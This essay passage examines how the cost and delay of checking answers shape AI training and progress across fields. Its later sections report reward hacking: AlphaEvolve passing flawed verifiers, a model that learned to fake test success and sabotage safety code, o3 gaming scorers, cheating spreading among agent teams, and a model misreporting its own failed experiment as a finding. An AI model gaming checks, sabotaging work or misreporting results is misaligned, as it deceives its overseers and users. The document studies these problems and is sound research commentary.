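People are far too slow to score every output of such a run. Chen, Yu and colleagues employed eight people for 15 working days to label the data for xVerify. The finished dataset contained 55,794 answers, many of which no person had checked. Even assuming the team had labelled them all, labelling 5.3 million outputs at the same pace would take it about 1,400 working days, more than five years. These raters also had a reference answer for every question.

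Checking without a reference takes much longer. The experts who marked the proofs in *Hard2Verify* spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions, an average of more than two and a half hours each. At that rate, one DeepSeek training step with 512 outputs would take about 1,280 hours of expert work. Wen and colleagues found that giving raters less time lowers the quality of the reward.

People's errors overlap less than those of a panel of models. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. A developer can therefore gain more from a second human opinion than from another model's, although each human opinion costs much more.

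Developers therefore usually limit their use of human judgement, for example by training a reward model or auditing a sample of outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used majority voting as the reward and obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random. Models can't replace all of the human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can at most halve the number of correct labels needed to measure the model's performance with the same precision. The proof doesn't cover training.

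For some tasks, the delay in checking an answer is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Whether a drug works or a business plan succeeds depends on events that take weeks or years, and extra chips don't speed them up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each update also has to wait for the scores from the previous step. If every check in DeepSeek's 10,400-step run took an hour and all the checks in a step ran at the same time, the checks alone would take 433 days, or 28 years if each check took a day.

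A developer can shorten the wait by using fewer steps with more outputs in each, or by continuing to generate outputs while earlier tests are still running. With the second method, the scores are for outputs from an earlier version of the model, and they become less relevant as the model changes. A developer can also train against a fast substitute, such as a simulation or a model that predicts the slow test's result. The substitute then becomes the verifier, and the generator can learn to exploit its errors long before the first real results arrive.

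## Observations of frontier systems

Most of the training experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, one kind of task and a few hundred steps. AI companies train their best models for much longer and on more realistic work, so researchers can study those models to see whether the same effects appear at full scale. Causes are harder to identify, because a company changes its verifiers, data, compute and model size together and publishes little about any of them.

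If Wei's law is right, AI should advance fastest in fields where checking is cheap. Results from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison.

### Mathematics that a program can check

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. (The company's own announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%.)

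When AI models proved new theorems in autumn 2026, there were no known proofs to check them against. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and both companies' proofs that VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that the four-dimensional sphere has only one smooth form. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result also has a Lean proof. With a Lean proof, people have to judge only the formal statement, not the argument.

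These results fit Wei's law, but a Lean proof shows only that the finished result is easy to check, not that training against Lean taught the model to find it. The model may have learned as much from reading mathematics, or from judges that scored written proofs. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee success. Nobody has found a Lean proof that settles P versus NP, though one would be easy to check.

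### Work that people have to judge

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger attempt in October. They graded models against the criteria Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100% meant Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

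The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A program could verify the 22% figure, but recognizing that the token limit caused the failures requires understanding the experiment.

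In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer who used such a model as a judge would reward the generator for the judge's faults, and averaging more verdicts wouldn't correct this.

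The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, found similar weaknesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates of models' "time horizons", the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It also added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments tests checking directly, and the result suggests that frontier models are still weak evaluators in at least one field without an answer key.

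The gap in current ability is clear, but Wei's law is about the speed of progress, and there the hard-to-check tasks have moved too.

| Task | Who or what checks | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Epoch's staff tasks, best model | Epoch's staff | 65%, October 2026 | 82%, November 2026 |
| Designing an evaluation | METR's researchers | "Clearly below the bar", 2025 | "Borderline above the bar", November 2026 |

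A rise of 17 points between two rounds a few weeks apart is fast, if the tasks and the grading stayed the same. But the size of a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be compared with that of a move from 5% to 97.6%, because the scales have nothing in common. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Tasks that nobody can score quickly and reliably are hard to use in training, and progress on them is hard to measure for the same reason.

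### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. They interviewed about fifteen people, examined internal data, and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less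 than other companies do.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. AI's help could widen the gap between fields if it is most useful for work with clear success criteria, such as making a training program run faster, because it would then speed up the research that such work can advance. But METR made no estimate for poorly specified tasks, so we can't tell from its result whether progress on them was slower.

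Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Easy checking doesn't always lead to a sudden jump in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring very fast progress on easily verified programming tasks. On that view, models might have had an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but they didn't get that far. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was about 50%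 faster than the long-run rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that a larger acceleration came afterwards.

### Other explanations for the gap

Solutions in mathematics and programming are easier to check than research plans, but these fields also have more training data. Mathematicians have published textbooks, worked solutions and proofs for centuries, and programmers have put a lot of code online, but few people write down why they dropped one research idea and pursued another. Data isn't a fully separate explanation, though, because easy checking helps developers create more of it. Once a program can check answers, a developer can generate new problems, as *RLVE* does, and keep only the solutions that pass.

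Domains also differ in how much AI companies invest in them. *METR Time Horizons*, which put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, cautions that this estimate is based only on coding tasks, on which AI companies concentrate. They may do so because customers pay for code, because it speeds up their own work, or because it is easy to check. Only the last reason supports Wei's law.

A comparison of mathematics and software engineering suggests that investment or data matters independently of how easily answers can be checked. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index. On the software part it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Programs can check answers in both fields, so ease of checking can't explain why a different company's model leads in each.

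The choice of benchmark can also exaggerate the gap. Most benchmarks are easy to grade, as Wei acknowledged, and Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train for the test. Their own collection is biased in the other direction, toward tasks that AI still fails. They removed a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

The two kinds of test also set different thresholds. A FrontierMath problem needs one right answer, while an employee's work has to be acceptable in every respect. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 97.6% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 in only 62% of attempts. At 82% per criterion, it does so in about 2%. A model could therefore be equally reliable at each part of the work in both fields and still score near the maximum in one and far lower in the other.

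Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to verify. But METR's tasks were also easier to do, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

Separating these explanations would require a control group, such as copies of one model trained with equal data and compute in two equally hard fields that differ only in how easily answers can be checked. Released products don't provide that comparison. The small experiments come closer, because researchers could change the verifier and keep everything else the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak rubric judge with a stronger one, the same generator improved more on the same questions. This makes it likely that verifier quality causes part of the gap between frontier fields, but not that it causes most of it.

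### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Even when a solution is easy to check, it may not be what people most wanted. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) publishes a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

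They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people could rarely do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. If a company announces solutions too quickly to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work, it may produce a list of true statements that few people understand.

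The proofs are correct, and a verifier is right to accept them, so this isn't reward hacking by a model. People disagree about what the true reward should be. If it includes explaining why a theorem is true and connecting it to other ideas, a proof checker measures only part of it, and nobody has an easy way to check the rest.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the meaning of understanding changes. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's results as they have interpreted each other's. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly supports him,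 since researchers posted simpler proofs within days. But that was one very prominent result, and the medallists worry that results will come too fast for people to give each one that much attention.

### AlphaEvolve and loose evaluators

Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve for research have seen it exploit flawed verifiers. A language model rewrites a program, an evaluator scores the program's output, and the next round starts from the best versions. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician's work includes designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics and proving general theorems from the examples the system finds. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that such systems can be used only in fields that have evaluators.

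*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Terence Tao co-wrote, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from using cheap, unreliable language models to judge an answer, and others from testing a condition at only a limited number of points.

A simple example, made up for illustration, shows how the second kind works. Suppose a function must be at least 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

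$$f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

equals 0 at all eleven points and is negative everywhere between them, so it passes.

The designer can close this loophole with a stricter test. If the tested points are a distance h apart, every other point lies within h/2 of one of them. If the function's slope is never steeper than L, its value can fall by at most Lh/2 over that distance. The verifier can therefore require

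$$f(x_i) \ge \frac{Lh}{2}$$

at every tested point, and any function that passes really is at least 0 everywhere. In the example L is about 31.4, so the function would need to reach about 1.57 at each point, and it fails. The price is some false negatives, since a valid function that touches 0 at a tested point fails as well. Testing more points makes h smaller and reduces them.

The mathematicians could notice the cheating because AlphaEvolve, unlike a training run, produces only a few final constructions for people to inspect.

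### Reward hacking by frontier language models

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a real training run in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used programming tasks from the company's production training that they knew a model could exploit. They also told the model about the exploits, either in documents that it read during training or in hints in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find the exploits without help.

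The model learned to make tests report success without solving the tasks. It then behaved badly in unrelated settings too. For example, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. A verifier's false positives can therefore harm a model's behavior beyond the tasks being checked, so verifiers have to meet a higher standard.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model still exploited the tests, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a belief taught in advance could replace this instruction. The study trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents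 did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Unlike most observations of frontier models, this study had a control group, which was trained on the same problems with the tests corrected.

Models also exploit scoring when nobody has taught them how. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to game the scoring in 30.4% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% at a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could read the whole scoring program. A developer can hide that program, but a model may still learn its weaknesses from the scores over a long training run.

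Companies report on reward hacking in system cards, the documents about testing and risks that they publish with a new model. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model wrote programs to fit particular tests 67% less often, on average, than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Such figures are useful for comparing models on one developer's tests, but they don't measure the rate of reward hacking in training, and they include only the hacks that the developer's checks detect.

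The reported rate of hacking can fall while the true rate rises. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its outputs and the developer detects 80% of the hacks, so the reported rate is 8%. If the next model hacks in 12% of its outputs but the developer detects only 30% of the hacks, the reported rate falls to 3.6%. To tell whether hacking had actually declined, the developer would need the true reward for a random sample of outputs, as in the audits that Moya and colleagues proposed.

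User accounts don't depend on a company's disclosures, but they are harder to evaluate. OpenAI's announcement presents GPT-6 Astra as the best-aligned model in the world. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. One would expect training against a model judge to produce this behaviour, but the account is one experienced observer's impression, and OpenAI hasn't released the training scores that could confirm the cause.

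### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent may copy another's exploit. Sumer Vaid (November 2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, with 17 preregistered experiments, six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

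In the training experiments, an exploit often did no harm because the generator almost never produced it. Copying between agents weakens this protection. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit. In a team of 256, the chance that at least one agent finds it is about 23%, and the others can then copy it. An audit that tests agents one at a time would miss most of this risk.

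Vaid's experiments include a controlled comparison, which observations of released systems lack. They measure how agents respond to each other, but they don't show how often real teams start to cheat or what happens if a developer then trains a model on the team's outputs.

Paul Christiano gave a much broader warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia, in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers have already observed reward hacking, which supports the second worry. The takeover risk is a forecast that depends on how capable models become and what else companies do to control them.

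In his 2022 exchange with Wentworth, Christiano was fairly optimistic about checking solutions. The two positions are compatible, because a flaw can be easy to confirm once someone points it out, even while companies train models against verifiers that nobody has thoroughly searched for flaws.
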